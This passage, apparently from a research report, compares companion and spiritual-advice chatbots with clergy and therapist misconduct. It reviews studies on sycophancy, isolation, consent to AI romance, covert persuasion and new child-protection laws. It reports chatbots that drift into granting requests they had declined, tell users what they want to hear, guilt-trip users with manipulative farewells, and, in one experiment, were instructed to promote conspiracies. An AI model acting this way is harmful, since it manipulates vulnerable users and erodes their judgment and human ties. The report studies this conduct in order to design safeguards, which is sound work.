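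Researchers who tried to measure the rate would have to decide what counts as a case. Vy Le, a mindfulness instructor in San Diego, uses AI as a "channeling" tool and told Bharath that while using it she felt the presence of her father, who killed himself 16 years ago. Sensing that the dead are near would not be strange in many religious traditions, and Le doesn't describe any harm. A sensible study would check whether the person later stopped sleeping, left a job or became unable to consider that they might be wrong. It would also need a comparison, because people had religious delusions long before chatbots, and an existing manic episode may cause someone to talk to a chatbot all night.

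The likely cause is sycophancy, which also makes chatbots drift in other long conversations. Heidi Campbell, who studies technology and religion at Texas A&M University, says that chatbots "tell us what we want to hear" and use data and patterns instead of spiritual discernment (*Millions turn to AI chatbots for spiritual guidance and confession*). Discernment means testing whether an experience really comes from God, usually with other people's help. According to KQED's programme, Muhammad was frightened by his encounter with the angel Gabriel and ran home to his family, and only there realised that it was a revelation. A person who tells a chatbot about a similar experience at night may not hear a second opinion.

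The pastor invented Susan's calling because it served him. A chatbot that tells a user something similar is usually building on what the user has already suggested, so a person who never hints at a special destiny is probably at little risk of being told they have one.

### Isolation and secrecy

Susan's pastor isolated her by blaming her husband for her loneliness. No study seems to have tested whether chatbots turn people against their other spiritual advisers. The closest evidence is about whether general assistants mention religion. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, a group of four American universities with religious roots, tested 27 language models with 150 questions about subjects such as grief, marriage and addiction. Christian reports in *AI models overlook religion, but also favor some faiths* that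 the models tended to leave religion out of their answers.

An answer that leaves religion out may miss a chance to remind a believer that she could talk to a priest or rabbi, though it doesn't isolate her. The consortium's researchers would prefer models to recognise when religious help is relevant without assuming that a user wants it. That seems right, but a referral to "your pastor" isn't always safe. It would have sent Susan back to the man who was abusing her. A model that suggests clergy should probably mention someone outside the congregation too.

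People can also become isolated without anyone recommending it. In AFP's *Virtual Jesus?*, Gilah Langner, a rabbi, says AI can leave people "isolated and not in an organic connection to a living tradition", because Jews need other Jews to help them interpret religious law. Michael Baggot, a Catholic priest, warns in a talk covered by Catholic News Agency that a chatbot may begin as a productivity tool and become "an intimate confidant and jealous lover". These are opinions, but they fit the French trial in which people who had daily personal conversations with AI ate more meals alone. That trial didn't study religion, so nobody knows whether spiritual chatbots keep people away from worship.

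Secrecy is the mechanism with the least evidence. Lindquist (2026), in a presentation on AI tools for pastoral care, lists "don't tell anyone" and "you only need me" as red flags. The list reflects practitioners' fears and doesn't establish that chatbots say either phrase to people seeking spiritual help. Users are often secretive without encouragement. AFP found that few people admit to consulting AI about religion, although some of the apps have had millions of downloads.

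This voluntary secrecy has some of the same effect. A conversation with a chatbot is at least as private as the emails and calls that hid the offenders in Garland's study. But a user loses very little by telling her sister about it, whereas Susan risked her marriage and her place in the church.

### Who interprets the text

Susan's pastor controlled how she understood her situation more completely than any chatbot controls how most users understand theirs. Those users can ask another chatbot the same question, open a Bible or call a friend.

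Developers have a weaker influence over far more people. Whoever builds a religious chatbot chooses its texts, and the reader may not notice what is missing. Jesus Interactive uses a translation from 1611, which carries no licensing fees. General assistants also have leanings. *The Economist* compared OpenAI's models with survey respondents and found the models more secular than people in any country, according to *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*. When models bring up religion, they favour some faiths over others, and Gina Christian reports that Catholicism is one of those favoured.

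A secular answer isn't necessarily biased, since many people who ask about grief don't want religious guidance. The consortium surveyed 1,125 American adults about when they expect an answer to mention religion. Those expectations are a better standard than how often a theologian would want religion mentioned, but the particular user's beliefs, which a chatbot can ask about, would be better still.

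The more common complaint is that chatbots exercise too little control. Noreen Herzfeld, who teaches at a Catholic school of theology in Minnesota, told Bharath that a person who wants to grow needs a teacher who can disagree. Most faiths ask people to give up things they would rather keep, such as a grudge. A chatbot that finds a verse to support the grudge is interpreting the text to suit the user. This is a different failure from the pastor's, and the user will find it much harder to resent.

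### What religious bodies think

Few religious bodies have made binding rules on AI. Fenton and Shannahan found only two official interventions. One is the Rome Call of 2020, in which the Vatican and companies such as Microsoft and IBM discussed ethical principles for AI. The other is a worldwide ban by Sikhism's governing body on generative AI that depicts the Sikh gurus and scriptures. The developers of KhalsaGPT, a Sikh chatbot, have stopped active work on it, citing concerns about inaccurate answers on sensitive matters.

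Pope Leo XIV devoted much of his first encyclical to AI. He says AI is never neutral because it takes on the character of the people who design, finance, regulate and use it. Zheng et al. report that he has also warned against relying on AI as an oracle. Simon Cross, who advises the Church of England on AI, thinks the church is so varied that it should offer principles and let local congregations apply them. He told Fenton and Shannahan that, in his own view, an intimate spiritual relationship with something that only mimics consciousness is "profoundly destructive to human beings".

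Muslim objections often concern the Quran, which many Muslims regard as the direct and unaltered word of God. One man whom Reuters (2026) interviewed asked whether a model that mixes together its training data can truly communicate Islamic meaning. An error could lead someone to treat a forbidden act as permissible. Some Muslims still find chatbots useful. Shaza Nasheha, a 37-year-old in Singapore, told *The Economist* that she often asks ChatGPT to explain Islamic concepts.

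Other leaders think even accurate answers lack something essential. Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk, told Anis that AI may help with information and insight but "can't actually transmit spirituality". A rabbi told Fenton and Shannahan that a chatbot can't hold a dying person's hand, and a Buddhist leader said that a robot can't experience suffering. Scientific American reports that Ilia Delio, a theologian at Villanova University, calls religious chatbots "shortcuts to God" because they let people skip the long engagement with texts that does them good.

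Supporters tend to compare AI with a book. Brother Govindananda belongs to the Self-Realization Fellowship, a Los Angeles organisation founded by the Indian guru Paramahansa Yogananda. He sees AI as the next way to reach the guru's teachings, though his organisation is moving slowly to prevent invented answers. Clergy from Anglican, Lutheran, Methodist and Presbyterian traditions have written a Church AI Toolkit of case studies, prayers and pastoral advice. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) suggests that AI could tell care providers about a patient's spiritual tradition, which would help the human adviser instead of competing with her.

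About 60% of church leaders use AI for personal purposes at least a few times a month, and 24% never do, according to Christian Daily International's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*. Clergy also have a stake in the matter, since a person satisfied with a chatbot may stop coming to see them. That doesn't refute their objections, but Vaidyanathan's family would want them to compare chatbots with the gurus and pastors people can actually reach, not only with good ones.

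The comparison to a book works well for Magisterium AI but badly for a chatbot that speaks as Jesus, because the chatbot can agree with a user's worst idea or ask her to stay. One of Fenton and Shannahan's interviewees, a Quaker who develops chatbots for the British government, said that his unit measures success by how little of a person's time a chatbot takes. A spiritual adviser judged by this measure would sometimes be too brief, but its developers would have no reason to make users depend on it.

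### Confessing to a company

A Catholic priest may never reveal what he hears in confession, and American courts generally can't force clergy to disclose what people tell them in confidence as spiritual advisers, though some states make exceptions, especially for child abuse. A person who types the same words into a commercial chatbot creates a record that a company holds, and no established equivalent of clergy privilege protects it. If the chatbot offers absolution, as Father Justin did, the person may also believe they no longer need to see a priest, although the Catholic Church teaches that only a priest can absolve them.

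Mike Schmitz, a Catholic priest, has asked whether what people pour out to a chatbot will at some point "become accessible to other people". For the police, the answer is that it rarely does. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* covers the second half of 2025:

| Request | Received | Led to disclosure | Accounts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 75 | 62 | 84 |
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 307 |
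| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 |

About 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in early 2026, so 84 accounts is roughly one in 11 million. The number is low because governments seldom ask for content. When they did ask, OpenAI disclosed data in 83% of cases, so the number would rise if they asked more often.

Those figures also cover only governments. In a divorce, a husband's lawyer might demand that the wife hand over her chats. A hacker might publish them, and the company may use them for training or advertising. Meta's promise not to choose advertisements from conversations about religion might not cover a confession of adultery, which the company could classify as a conversation about marriage.

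Religious organisations collect data too. When Fenton asked Apostle Stephen for details of congregations in Coventry, it first required his name, email address and phone number. He declined, and it led him through a prayer for salvation, then requested the same three details again. A human evangelist might also ask a convert for a phone number, but most would hesitate to require one before giving out a church's address.

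A copy of a living pastor also raises the question of whether he can read the conversations. If he can, a woman who tells the copy about her marriage may also be telling someone she sees at church, but if he can't, nobody there will know if she is in danger. Either arrangement could be defensible, provided she knows which one applies before she begins.

The record also gives the user evidence of what was said, which a confessional does not. Susan could not prove what her pastor told her while he held her hand in prayer, and his word would have counted for more than hers. Someone whose chatbot has told her that God wants her to leave her husband can show the transcript to a friend, another minister or a court.

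## Which findings about human professionals do not carry over to machines?

Susan went to her pastor for help with her husband's depression, and the pastor wanted a sexual relationship. Research on professional misconduct mostly concerns cases like this, in which the helper wants something the client did not come for. But a man who pays for an AI girlfriend is seeking romance, and the software has no desires. Some findings about therapists and clergy therefore don't apply to his case, and others apply for a different reason.

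### Why the misconduct happens

Much of the human research is about what kind of professional offends. Celenza and Gabbard (2003), in *Analysts Who Commit Sexual Boundary Violations*, draw on more than 200 cases of therapists, doctors and clergy whom they had evaluated, treated or advised on. Gabbard judged that fewer than a quarter of his cases were psychopathic or severely narcissistic predators. Of Celenza's 48 cases, 36 had become involved with only one patient, in what seemed to be a long romance. Such a therapist is typically going through a divorce, a bereavement, a lawsuit or some other crisis, and depends on his work for his sense of worth. Many predators refuse evaluation, so these figures probably understate their share.

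Distinguishing remorseful one-time offenders from predators is useful with human therapists, because the former may respond to carefully monitored rehabilitation and the latter will not. The distinction is no use for classifying language models, because a model's conduct depends on its training and instructions, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) showed in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that the researchers had told either to promote the theory or to argue against it. The models could do both effectively. An added instruction to give only accurate information greatly weakened the promotion, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a theory at all. No therapist's conduct changes so much with one added instruction, though the experiments didn't involve romance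 or counselling.

Research on lonely or narcissistic therapists tells us just as little about how the company behind a model pursues revenue.

Findings about self-deception also lose much of their relevance. Gabbard once hoped that teaching clinicians about early boundary crossings would prevent worse ones. According to Psychiatric News' *Clinicians Need to Be Sensitive to Patient-Doctor Boundaries, Says Gabbard* (2016), he became much less optimistic because clinicians who knew the rules kept justifying exceptions to themselves. Some decided that an ethical career had earned them a small lapse. A model can't feel that it has earned anything, so training might work better on chatbots than on therapists. But knowing the rule isn't enough for chatbots either, since in the drift tests they often declined a request and then granted it a few messages later.

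Research on the settings in which misconduct occurs is more likely to transfer. *Sexual Violation of Patients by Physicians*, by DuBois, Walsh and colleagues, examined how motive, means and opportunity combined in 101 cases. A companion app lacks a doctor's motive, but its long private conversations with people who trust it provide plenty of opportunity. Users may also be as slow as patients to see a problem. *The Ethics of Care Under Threat*, a study of doctors accused of sexual misconduct in a Brazilian state, notes that patients often recognise abuse only when it intensifies.

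Isolation causes harm differently with pastors and chatbots. It helps an abusive pastor hide his abuse. A chatbot has nothing to hide, but a woman who talks to one alone every night has nobody to tell her that its advice is poor or that she looks exhausted. Garland's work on congregations can therefore help show where to look for harm from AI, but not how much to expect.

### Can an adult consent to an AI romance?

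The ban on sex with clients protects people who came for treatment. Some patients start therapy hoping for "true love", according to *This Couldn't Happen to Me*, a guide for clinicians. The therapist must still refuse them because he offered treatment. That reason does not apply to a company that sells an AI girlfriend, because the company has offered romance.

A minority of people use chatbots for romance, but the practice is not rare. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, asked Character.AI users to describe their relationships with chatbots. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots a year later, fewer than 4% described a romantic or intimate partner in either survey, while about 40% described a supportive companion. Young adults may be more interested. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, cite a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18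 to 30, in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married said they regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner.

The autonomy argument starts from the freedom adults already have to choose partners their friends dislike and to enjoy fantasies. Someone who picks a romantic AI companion, designs its personality and knows it is software has not been misled about its role. A ban would take away something they value in order to protect them from a betrayal that has not happened.

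Refusing a user can also hurt. Chen and Hiniker appear to have interviewed the same 16 young adults as *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. One woman told her AI companion that she loved it, and for several days it replied that she should love someone in the real world. She told it that this hurt her and that people can love objects too, and eventually it agreed to be with her. For her, the relationship began then, though a drift test would score the companion's change as a failure.

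These romances can affect other people, which is one weakness of the argument. Another woman told Chen and Hiniker that her AI companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim of that". This gives him a reason to object, but not usually anyone else a reason to intervene, since adults are also free to neglect their partners for work or video games.

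A more serious reply is that consent weakens as dependence grows. When a man downloads the app, he agrees to try it. His continued use shows continued agreement only if he can stop, and some users say they can't. Seven of the 16 broke up with their companions, and five of the seven went back. One man hid his use of Kindroid from friends who disapproved of AI. He hated lying to them but said, "I just cannot stop using it." A woman who tried to leave her companion said the experience "feels like taking drugs".

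Some users may also never clearly choose to have an AI companion. In the Character.AI study, people who used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, and told the chatbots more about themselves. A person who began out of curiosity could become dependent on a companion.

Finding it hard to leave doesn't by itself cancel consent, because people also return to human partners and feel dreadful without them. Other participants left easily. One man lost interest when his exams ended, and a woman deleted her app about two months after the break-up with a human partner that had led her to it. But a user's statement that he consents isn't enough to show that he does. Celenza and Gabbard report that patients often said they had consented to sex with their therapists at the time.

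The autonomy argument is strong enough to rule out a general ban on AI romance for adults. It doesn't justify everything a company might do to keep them as users, since a man who agreed to have an AI girlfriend did not agree to be made to feel guilty whenever he says goodbye. It also doesn't justify a general assistant that starts flirting with a husband who asked for help with an apology. Respect for autonomy can even support limits. One student had to put her phone in a drawer to stop texting her companion when she should have been studying, and she would have liked help stopping.

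### Comfort and displacement

Sex with a therapist offers clients so little that a profession loses almost nothing by forbidding it, but AI companions offer their users more. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports experiments on whether they relieve loneliness. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a companion did so more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The review also describes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students not assigned the app.

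These results seem to conflict with the University of British Columbia trial, in which texting another student reduced loneliness and texting a chatbot did little. The review points out that the human partners had met briefly in person beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Either could have given the human partners an advantage.

The evidence that companions support treatment comes mostly from individual accounts. The man who couldn't stop using Kindroid sees a therapist twice a week. When he has an autistic meltdown between sessions, he goes to his room, talks to his companions for about 20 minutes and comes back calm. A woman with depression and anxiety says she takes her medication more reliably because her companion reminds her. Another man stopped his medication and left therapy after his companion helped him manage stress. He considers this a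 success, and he may be right, but Chen and Hiniker note that patients and therapists should usually make such decisions together.

The best evidence that AI displaces human contact comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned some to abstain for two weeks and the rest for one day, and blocked access to more than thirty assistants. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people differ) and interacted more with people in person by 0.18 standard deviations. The difference in loneliness persisted in a survey two weeks after the experiment, although only 442 people answered it.

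These participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and information, and only 3.2% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Yet some said that while abstaining they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked AI. So an AI system doesn't have to be a companion to take the place of other people. But everyone knew how long they had to abstain, and some may have reported the improvement they expected. Abstaining had no significant effect on their emotional state or broader psychological well-being.

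The evidence on companions themselves is weaker. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them answered a second survey about a year later. In the second survey, people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being, though both links were modest. Chatbot use and human contact were measured at the same time, so the same pattern could appear if people with little company turned to chatbots. Users with few social ties have the most reason to want a companion, but Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that those who seek emotional support from companions also tend to have lower well-being.

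A companion can comfort people and still displace some of their human contact. A lonely student, for example, may feel better after an hour with one but accept fewer invitations over a term. The average harm in these studies is much milder than the suicide attempts and hospital admissions that psychologists reported among patients who had had sex with a therapist. A ban on companions would spare some users a small loss of human contact, but would also take away what the man with Kindroid relies on between sessions. The ban on sex with clients is therefore a poor model for regulating companions.

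### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Clinicians usually describe boundary erosion as slow. A chatbot can breach a boundary within a few messages, but we can't infer from this how quickly the user changes. The longest experiment on covert influence by a chatbot is about politics.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

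| | Shift in attitude | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The effect of an open conversation fades, but probably not enough to close this gap. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the 21 points faded at that rate, 8 or 9 would remain.

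The result is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot can quietly reverse people's convictions just by being part of their lives for two months. It also fits other research on how AI persuades. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, apparently because it supplied more information faster. When the researchers restricted an AI system to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. A chatbot that slips an argument into a conversation about something else has little room to supply information. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that the large effects in studies have not appeared in the real world.

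Slow emotional influence could still work better than slow political influence. An economic policy may seldom come up in eight weeks of ordinary use, but an AI girlfriend's relationship with her user comes up almost every time they talk. The covert chatbot argued against people's existing views, while a companion usually tells them what they want to hear. Users can also become attached without changing their opinions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer manner alone left people somewhat sadder when conversations ended.

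An openly persuasive conversation may be the closer comparison for people who ask a chatbot for advice. Velez and colleagues think survey experiments overstate the political danger because chatbots can't force anyone into such a conversation. But people who confide in a chatbot often raise the subject themselves. The husband in the invented case asked directly whether it would be wrong to leave, and the chatbot told him he had already given enough.

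We can't infer that such an answer would move him by 21 points, because nobody had instructed his chatbot to end the marriage, and he presumably cares more about his marriage than most people care about an economic policy. But the experiment suggests that a direct answer to a direct question could affect him more than months of hints. People who check for harm only by looking for gradual manipulation might miss that kind of influence.

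### One design, millions of users

Most of the therapists Celenza saw had become involved with only one patient each. But a company can change how its chatbot talks to every user in a single update, so an effect too small to matter with one patient can matter a great deal at that scale.

The loneliness result from Zhao and colleagues shows how. Suppose that using AI makes everyone lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations, that loneliness follows a bell curve, and that the loneliest 10% of people count as severely lonely. Without AI, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If everyone moves 0.10 closer to it, the share above the cutoff becomes:

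P(Z > 1.28 − 0.10) ≈ 0.119

The share of users who are severely lonely rises from 10% to about 11.9%, which is 19,000 more people in every million. Hardly any of them would notice such a small change in themselves. This is only an illustration, because the real effect may differ from person to person and the participants were people willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

A licensing board deals with one therapist at a time, but an AI company can fix a fault for every user overnight, so corrections spread as widely as mistakes. These corrections can also hurt users. One woman's companion on Claude had promised to love her forever, then began refusing intimate conversation after a safety update. She accused it of dishonesty, and she says each new tightening of the restrictions leads to another small argument.

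Chatbots also leave a written record. A therapy session usually leaves only the therapist's notes and two people's memories, so researchers had to rely on anonymous questionnaires. A company, or outside researchers to whom it gives access, can search its chatbot logs for breaches without waiting for anyone to confess or complain. Researchers can also run experiments, as Zhao and colleagues did when they took AI away from people at random, whereas nobody could ethically assign patients to an abusive therapist.

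Some users don't mind a company keeping a record of their conversations. One man told Chen and Hiniker that his girlfriend had repeated something he told her, and that it had spread among his friends. He thought his secrets were safer with his AI companion because "to a big company, it's nothing". He is probably right that no employee would gossip about him, but the company could give a court a searchable transcript, which his friends could not have done.

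A transcript also omits most of what happens after the user stops chatting. Zhao and colleagues had to ask participants how much time they spent with other people, because a chat log doesn't show whether someone stayed home instead of having dinner with a friend.

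## Which design rules follow, and which are already law?

The evidence on therapists and clergy supports eight rules for companion AI and spiritual-advice AI. American states have written parts of most of these rules into laws that protect children. Adults have much less legal protection from chatbots, although professional codes protect adults from their therapists.

Two laws from September and October 2026 list forbidden behaviour in detail. From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) will prohibit twelve features for users under 18. From July 2027, California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, will require companies to take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of behaviour with children, according to the text that CalMatters (2026) publishes. The table compares both laws with the eight rules.

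| Rule | New York, under 18 | California, under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| State the role and keep to it | No implying a personal or professional relationship, or an authority role | Repeated notice that it is AI; no diagnosis or treatment |
| Claim no feelings or needs, and don't induce guilt | No suggesting human emotions; no emotional appeals | No claims of emotion |
| Don't suggest exclusivity | No encouraging secrecy or isolation | No claims to a special relationship |
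| Don't turn support into romance | No implying a personal relationship; no sexually explicit content | No simulated romantic interest |
| Don't sell at moments of distress | Nothing specific | No purchases framed as necessary to the relationship |
| Don't speak with divine authority | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Let people leave, and end services with notice | Nothing specific | No discouraging breaks; nothing on notice |
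| Refuse warmly and refer onwards | No discouraging users from seeking help | Referral in a crisis |

### Role and religious authority

Gutheil and Gabbard consider role the essential boundary, and a chatbot should likewise state its role and keep to it. Otherwise the user's expectations clash, as they did for the user who could not be sure whether Claude or "Aiden" would answer. If a husband tells a general assistant that his marriage is failing, it could offer to help him think and find the right words, and add that it isn't a counsellor and won't check on him tomorrow. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite when it agreed to nightly check-ins with a newly sober man. Some models can keep to a role under pressure. In the CoMPASS tests, the two Claude models hardly encouraged users' attachment over 12 turns.

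Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI. The husband could read that notice and still not know whether he is using a confidant, a flirting partner or a moral adviser. Several of the laws also prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and Colorado's extends the ban to other health care providers, dietitians and lawyers.

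American states don't license clergy, so a ban on impersonating licensed professionals would not have stopped Father Justin from hearing confessions. The rule against speaking with divine authority comes from cases like Susan's, in which a congregant could not check her pastor's claims about what God wanted. Laws such as the Texas statute punish clergy who exploit spiritual dependence for sex, but they don't cover bad advice. New York's new law prohibits both authority roles and characters that seem to be alive, so it might apply to a Jesus avatar that talks to a 15-year-old.

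Legislators have good reason to hesitate before extending such a rule to adults, because courts would have to decide who may speak for God. Developers could adopt a milder version in which the chatbot attributes each teaching to a text and mentions where believers disagree. An angry man who asked "Krishna" about his duty would then hear how other Hindus interpret it, and he might reconsider. Researchers need to test whether this wording makes users less deferential.

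### Do reminders help?

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that it's time to take a break. SB 1119 replaces this duty with broader protections for children, including periodic notices.

Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human can prevent attachment only if they become attached because they forget. Most people who become attached seem to remember, including the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues and the woman whose companion threatened to kill itself.

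Reminders might also hurt people. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study was hurt when her companion told her to love someone in the real world. A standard notice is less personal, but someone describing a painful experience could still take it as a rejection. A useful trial would randomly assign people to see reminders or not, and measure their distress and their contact with other people as well as their beliefs about the chatbot.

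The advice to take a break is better justified, because it gives people a point at which to stop. California's new law goes further by limiting children to one hour at a time and two hours a day by default, and only a parent can change these limits. They could leave more time for friends, but they probably won't prevent boundary erosion, since the adaptive patients in Cheng's study got a breach in fewer than five turns on average, which takes minutes.

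### Feelings, guilt and exclusivity

Therapists are supposed to keep their own needs out of treatment, and Freud forbade analysts to take advantage of a patient's love. An AI companion that claims to suffer when its user leaves breaks both rules. The guilt this causes matters more than the claim to have feelings. A character in a romance can be sad without harming the reader, but a companion that says it is sad because the user is going to bed pressures them to stay.

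The British trial showed that companies can reduce attachment by changing a chatbot's design. But its cold and warm chatbots differed in too many ways to show how much removing only the claims to have feelings would reduce attachment.

New York's law prohibits chatbots from suggesting to minors that the chatbots experience human emotions, and also prohibits emotional appeals. An Oregon law addresses the harm more directly. If a company has reason to believe that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to prevent statements that simulate emotional dependence on the user. For adults, a rule against chatbots using guilt and simulated need would be enough, and would still let them use novelists' techniques with people who enjoy them.

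The rule against exclusivity comes from the finding that abusive clergy isolate the people they exploit, as Susan's pastor did. A chatbot can isolate someone by presenting itself as the only listener who understands. Lindquist's red flags for pastoral tools closely match the behavior New York will prohibit with minors. California prohibits claims to understand a child because of a special or unique relationship.

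There is little direct evidence that such bans reduce isolation. The participants who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks discovered that a chatbot can take up someone's evenings without suggesting that he avoid his friends. The bans are still worth having, because telling people that nobody else understands them adds nothing of value to a companion.

### Romance

By analogy with the ban on sex with clients, a product offering support should not turn the relationship into a romance. This rule does not apply to adults who have chosen a romantic companion. Training can affect how models respond to attached users, since models from different companies responded very differently to them in the CoMPASS tests.

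Lawmakers have gone further for minors. California's new law prohibits chatbots from simulating romantic interest in any child, even one who asks for it. In June 2026 the British government announced a plan to keep under-18s away from "romantic companion" chatbots. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, objects that this approach mistakes the main danger, because teenagers overwhelmingly use ChatGPT, and they use it as a confidant. He is right that a ban on romantic products would miss most of the confiding. But AI romance is worth preventing even if few teenagers have one, so his objection supports keeping the ban and adding rules about confidants.

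### Selling and leaving

Most therapists in Borys and Pope's survey ruled out selling products to clients. Similarly, an AI should not sell to users at moments of distress, as the companion app did to the grieving woman. In California, companies will have to prevent their chatbots from asking children for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". They also may not use what a child confides in a chat to target advertising at that child, though they may use an interest in goods or services the child expresses in the same session.

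A company could follow this rule by detecting distress and postponing the offer, but it would then have to analyse people's grief for commercial reasons, even if only to leave them alone. It would be simpler to show offers only when someone installs the app or opens the account page. The company would lose some sales, but it wouldn't have to judge how sad a customer was, and an auditor could check the timing without reading any conversations.

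The APA code's rules on termination imply that AI companies should let people leave easily and give notice before ending a service. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues give good reason to think that making it easy to leave would work, because people wrote much more after saying goodbye when the companion's farewell was manipulative. California prohibits discouraging children from taking breaks or suggesting that they need to return frequently. That would cover the companion that made its user doubt her decision to delete the app, if she were a minor.

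The two California laws don't require a company to warn users before it withdraws a companion. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI that would have covered adults as well as children. Companies offering emotional companionship would have had to provide an easy way out, stop when a user asked to leave, and handle the withdrawal of a service properly, for instance by giving advance notice. The draft also called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use.

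Advance notice gives users time to save their conversations or find another source of support. It also causes dread, which a company could ease by helping them move.

### Refusing without abandoning people

A chatbot that keeps to its limits can still abandon its user, as a psychologist in the Brown University study complained. A good refusal explains what the chatbot can't do, stays with the person's problem and suggests somebody who can help. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, showed parents and experts in developmental psychology excerpts from young people's conversations on Character.AI. Instead of abrupt refusals, participants preferred "soft stops", which steer a conversation away from danger. These are the preferences of adults rather than of the young people who would receive the refusals.

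Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionBench*, built this preference into a test of 28 AI systems in Chinese and English. A simulated user, which they trained on real conversations, talks with each system for 20 turns. Judges from three families of language models then rate ten abilities on a scale from 1 to 10. One of these is boundaries and safety, for which the judges check four things:

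- whether the system avoids diagnosing the user
- whether it refuses warmly
- whether it directs people in a crisis to help
- whether it avoids promising too much

A cold refusal therefore lowers a system's boundary score, even if refusing was correct. The judges also look for 18 harmful patterns in three grades of severity. To get the final score, the researchers average the scores for the abilities that apply, put that average and the penalty for harmful patterns on a common scale, and subtract the penalty.

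A second measure tracks the simulated user's trust. Each user reveals certain feelings or experiences in stages, and only if the system earns her trust. If it judges, lectures or rushes her, she closes up and is slow to open up again. In one example, a woman who is getting married next year says she is terrified of it. She says more when the system recognises that she fears losing her say over her own life, but withdraws when it gives a warmer-sounding reply that calls her "sweetheart" and tells her the fear is normal.

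Liu and colleagues found that systems built for role-play ranked near the bottom. Across all the systems, the main failure was offering superficial warmth instead of real help. This fits SoulChat's poor results in MindEth-Bench.

The benchmark has two weaknesses as a guide to boundaries. First, boundaries are only one of the ten abilities it scores, so if a system's boundary score fell from 8 to 3, its average would fall by only half a point before penalties. Second, its second measure treats deeper disclosure as a success, so a companion that excelled at drawing out secrets for a company to store and use for advertising would score well. A good therapist also encourages people to confide, but has a duty to keep what they say confidential.

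The law requires referral mainly in emergencies. According to Tobey and colleagues, all twelve state laws require a procedure for recognising suicidal thoughts and directing users to help. Oregon's also requires further intervention, informed by clinical practice, if a person keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. These procedures usually won't cover a man whose marriage is failing, so whether he gets a good referral depends on the developer.

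### Developers' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave, and most of these rules cover adults as well as children. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Two months later it added principles for teenagers, which rule out immersive romantic role-play.

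Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows the model to give emotional support while encouraging people to have other sources of support. Businesses that build products on Claude may not instruct it to manipulate users against those users' interests. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere.

These documents apply to general assistants, which people confide in most, and they contain much of what the eight rules require. But each company can rewrite its own rules, and a user harmed when a model breaks them has no licensing board to complain to. The documents also mostly cover what the model writes, so a model can follow its constitution fully while the company that runs the app shows a grieving woman a payment screen.

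Some companies have restricted access instead. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in late 2025, as Liu and colleagues note.

### Laws that depend on age

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, was the first companion law with protections tailored to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so a general assistant may count as a companion. Companies must tell adults they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was human, and must have a procedure for preventing suicidal content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

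An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes an early draft of the law that would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. This duty would have covered all users, including adults, but it is not in the final law.

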